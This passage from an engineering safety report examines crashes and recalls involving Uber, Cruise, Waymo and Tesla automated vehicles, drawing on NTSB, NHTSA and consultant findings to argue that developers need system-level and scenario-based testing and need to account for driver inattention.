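| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. This happened repeatedly as the woman walked across the road, so the software kept treating her as a new object. Uber's designers had also given pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman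 that way consistently.

At first there was plenty of time. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.8 metres per second) and the woman was about 107 metres away, so stopping would have required braking at only

19.8² / (2 × 107) ≈ 1.8 metres per second squared.

The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited the system to 7.

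Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

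Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because a separate setting limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Reviewing the delay alone would not have shown how much the two settings depended on each other.

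The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph maximum for Volvo's pedestrian braking, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, Uber had removed a safeguard that would probably have helped and had not fully replaced it.

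The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

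Uber's driving record gave little warning of the crash. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test locations, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. But 50,000 trips without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one trip in 17,000 is fatal. The trips also tested the software and the operators together, so they did not show what the software would do if an operator looked away.

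A frame-by-frame accuracy score would have counted the wrong classifications, but it would not have shown that each change in classification erased the record of the woman's movement. Engineers could have found that by feeding the prediction software a steadily moving object whose label kept changing. They could also have simulated a person crossing away from a crosswalk with no operator to intervene. This scenario was foreseeable before the crash, because Uber already trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software from September 2018, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

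### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped and then dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the report's timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The times below are relative to the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

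- 7.7 seconds before: the taxi's software predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane. The taxi keeps accelerating, because the prediction has her out of the way in time.
- 4.8 seconds before: the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider that the two might collide.
- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hits her in the neighbouring lane.
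- 2.0 seconds before: the taxi loses its continuous track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently.
- 0.78 seconds before: she enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead.
- 0.25 seconds before: the taxi commands braking and steering.
- Contact: the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detector wrongly registers a side impact.
- 1.78 seconds after: the taxi comes to a stop with her underneath.
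- 1.83 seconds after: it starts to pull over and drags her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stops for good.

Exponent found that the taxi would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It took 0.53 seconds to issue the braking command and covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres in that time. It was then responding to an unidentified obstacle in the road, because it was no longer tracking the pedestrian it had tracked for more than half a minute.

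The pull-over was itself a safeguard. It was meant to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle has stopped somewhere stable. Leaving a traffic lane is often sensible after a minor side impact, but a car that has run someone over should stay where it is. The choice between pulling over and staying put depended on the collision detector, so one perception error made the safeguard cause further injury. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the Exponent report that contributed to the decision to move: the taxi misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own location.

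Two other safeguards fell short. Remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds and could see and hear that it had hit someone, but it was already moving. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made a wheel slip. A fault monitor then detected the slip, though not its cause, and brought the taxi gradually to a halt. Without that monitor, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

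Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was largely what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. Tests of the collision detector alone could have revealed it if they had included people very close to the bumper, where the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view. The side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

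Engineers could also have found the weakness without knowing how often the collision detector was wrong. If it classifies a side impact as frontal, the taxi blocks a lane for a few minutes, but if it classifies a frontal impact as a side impact, the taxi may drag a person. Because the second error is so much worse, the taxi should have stayed still until someone had checked, and Koopman argues that it should have needed at least a remote assistant's approval to move. A test drive was unlikely to produce this sequence of events, but a hazard analysis that examined each wrong output would have covered it.

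Cruise's November 2023 recall addressed this behaviour. According to NHTSA, the company said the defect was that the collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have remained stationary.

The aftermath also exposed a weakness in oversight that depends on companies' own reports. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel examined these disclosures but left engineers to assess the safety of the vehicles.

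### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's driverless taxis have a low overall crash rate but have failed repeatedly in particular situations. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's taxis slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

The cause was a planning error, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had recognised the buses. Their software included features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had not caused the problem until a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was holding up the bus, and it would move on.

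Tests of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this. The new version may have predicted traffic better on average, and the danger arose only when its output was combined with an older rule about priority vehicles. A closed-loop simulation of a stopped school bus, run with the old and new releases, would have been much more likely to show the car moving off. This case therefore supports system-level testing, provided the tests include school buses.

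Waymo's monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. By 17 November, eight weeks after that event, all affected cars had new software that no longer put avoiding obstruction ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the district's incidents happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

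An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly stopped the car and requested help, but the human safeguard gave the wrong answer. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, so a comparison with average drivers would have made the car's behaviour look normal.

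In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This may mean that later improvements worked, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and not every violation leads to a citation.

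### Flooded roads and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

This looks mainly like a planning error, since the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Better perception could still have helped, because the planner needs some estimate of the water's depth to avoid blocking traffic for puddles. Testing the water detector alone would have given a reassuring result, while a simulated flood would have shown whether the car stopped.

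The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. The weakness may therefore have existed for four years without appearing in the company's crash statistics, because few trips involve deep floodwater on a fast road.

Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. That can work only if Waymo can tell in advance which roads are likely to flood. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim measure and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The interim restrictions applied to faster roads, so these incidents don't necessarily mean the restrictions failed in the conditions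 they covered, but they do show that the broader problem remained.

The software made errors of both perception and planning at construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs on a freeway and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. In those cases the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

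A test of sign recognition could have revealed the Phoenix problem, but it would not have covered cases where cars recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else. Covering those cases required testing perception and planning together.

Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. The cars ran the same software and encountered the same signs and cones, so a single weakness affected several of them within hours. Statistical estimates that treat each mile as an independent trial understate this risk, because one unusual road layout can cause the same error in every car that passes.

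Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which gives some protection even when recognition is uncertain.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone events caused no injuries or collisions.

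The June remedy may have prevented many other entries, but it did not eliminate the problem. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. According to CBS News, the company has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, so a good average crash rate will not be enough.

### Tesla and the human supervisor

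In cars with driver assistance, the driver is the main safeguard. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and correct its mistakes. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane near Mountain View, California, and into the area between the freeway and an exit. With no car detected ahead, it accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph over the last three seconds and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver.

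The NTSB's 2020 report on the crash attributed the steering error to limitations in the vision software, which failed to keep the car in its lane. The car's emergency braking was a separate safeguard, but Tesla had not designed it to detect this kind of barrier, so it neither warned the driver nor braked. The car sensed no hands on the wheel during the final six seconds, and the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone.

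Tesla used the force drivers applied to the steering wheel to judge whether they were paying attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and the NTSB found this monitoring ineffective. Tests of lane detection on worn road markings could have revealed the steering error. Engineers could have separately studied whether drivers would correct the error in time by recording where drivers looked on long trips.

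NHTSA later found the same problem on a larger scale. By the time it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The agency could judge how long the hazard had been visible for 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds.

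Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and other measures meant to keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether these changes were adequate, citing further crashes in updated cars. Some of the changes required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse them.

Supervision often fails because people, including professional operators as well as car owners, find it hard to keep watching a system that rarely needs them. The NTSB calls the resulting inattention automation complacency. The Tempe operator had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but it rarely checked the recordings.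 It had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

Driver complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error in 100 hours and the driver corrects 99% of them, so the car crashes once in 10,000 hours. Engineers then reduce the errors to one in 1,000 hours, but the driver pays less attention and corrects only 90%. The car still crashes once in 10,000 hours. In a safety case, engineers therefore can't apply a correction rate measured with an early version of the software to a more reliable one.

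After the crash, Uber treated the supervisor as a component that could fail. It put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Remote assistants may not become inattentive in the same way, but they see the scene through a camera and may connect only after the car has acted, as happened in San Francisco.

### What the cases have in common

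Most of these failures occurred where one part of the system relied on another. Uber's path prediction depended on stable classifications, Cruise's pull-over on a correct report of the impact, and Waymo's rule about priority vehicles on sound predictions. Testing each part separately or driving many ordinary trips could miss such dependencies. The most useful tests would have fed one part a plausible error from another and recorded what the vehicle did.

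Most of the situations also involved things developers could foresee without millions of miles of driving, such as jaywalkers, school buses, floods and roadworks. Cruise's crash was more unusual, although Koopman points out that developers must expect driverless cars to encounter crashes caused by others. In the terms of ISO 21448, engineers knew about most of the scenarios but had not established that the vehicle handled them safely.

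The recalls suggest that a remedy needs its own evidence. Waymo corrected the behaviours it had identified, but its cars later passed more school buses and entered more construction zones. At least one of the new incidents, in Austin, had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. Evidence that a specific software error has been fixed is therefore not enough to show that the car now stops for school buses.

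### The crashes that did not happen

This small selection cannot show how often later stages fail, because investigators rarely hear about the times those stages succeed. Suppose one fleet's detectors miss 1,000 hazards a year, and later stages prevent a crash in 990 of those cases. A second fleet's detectors miss 20 hazards a year, and later stages prevent a crash in ten. Each fleet has ten crashes, and the later stages failed in all of them. Someone reading only the crash files could not tell that later stages worked 99% of the time in the first fleet and half the time in the second, or that the first fleet's detectors missed 50 times as many hazards.

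A driver's corrections can hide a defect too. The driver who died in Mountain View had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. He had corrected it each time, so there was no crash to investigate.

Investigators do see some partial successes. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The braking may have prevented a much worse injury. If the car had stopped just short, there would probably have been no federal investigation, even though the event would have provided as much evidence about the detector and the brakes.

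Investigators also choose cases for their severity, public interest and available data. Waymo owns its cars and can search their recordings for similar events, whereas a manufacturer that collects less data may find fewer defects and issue fewer recalls. Hindsight adds another bias, because the test that would have exposed a fault seems obvious once a pedestrian has died, but beforehand it was one of thousands of possible tests.

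To estimate how well later stages work, developers would have to count both the errors those stages corrected and the errors they did not. Driving logs contain some of this evidence, such as occasions when an operator braked before the software did. Crash and recall reports contain only a small part of it.
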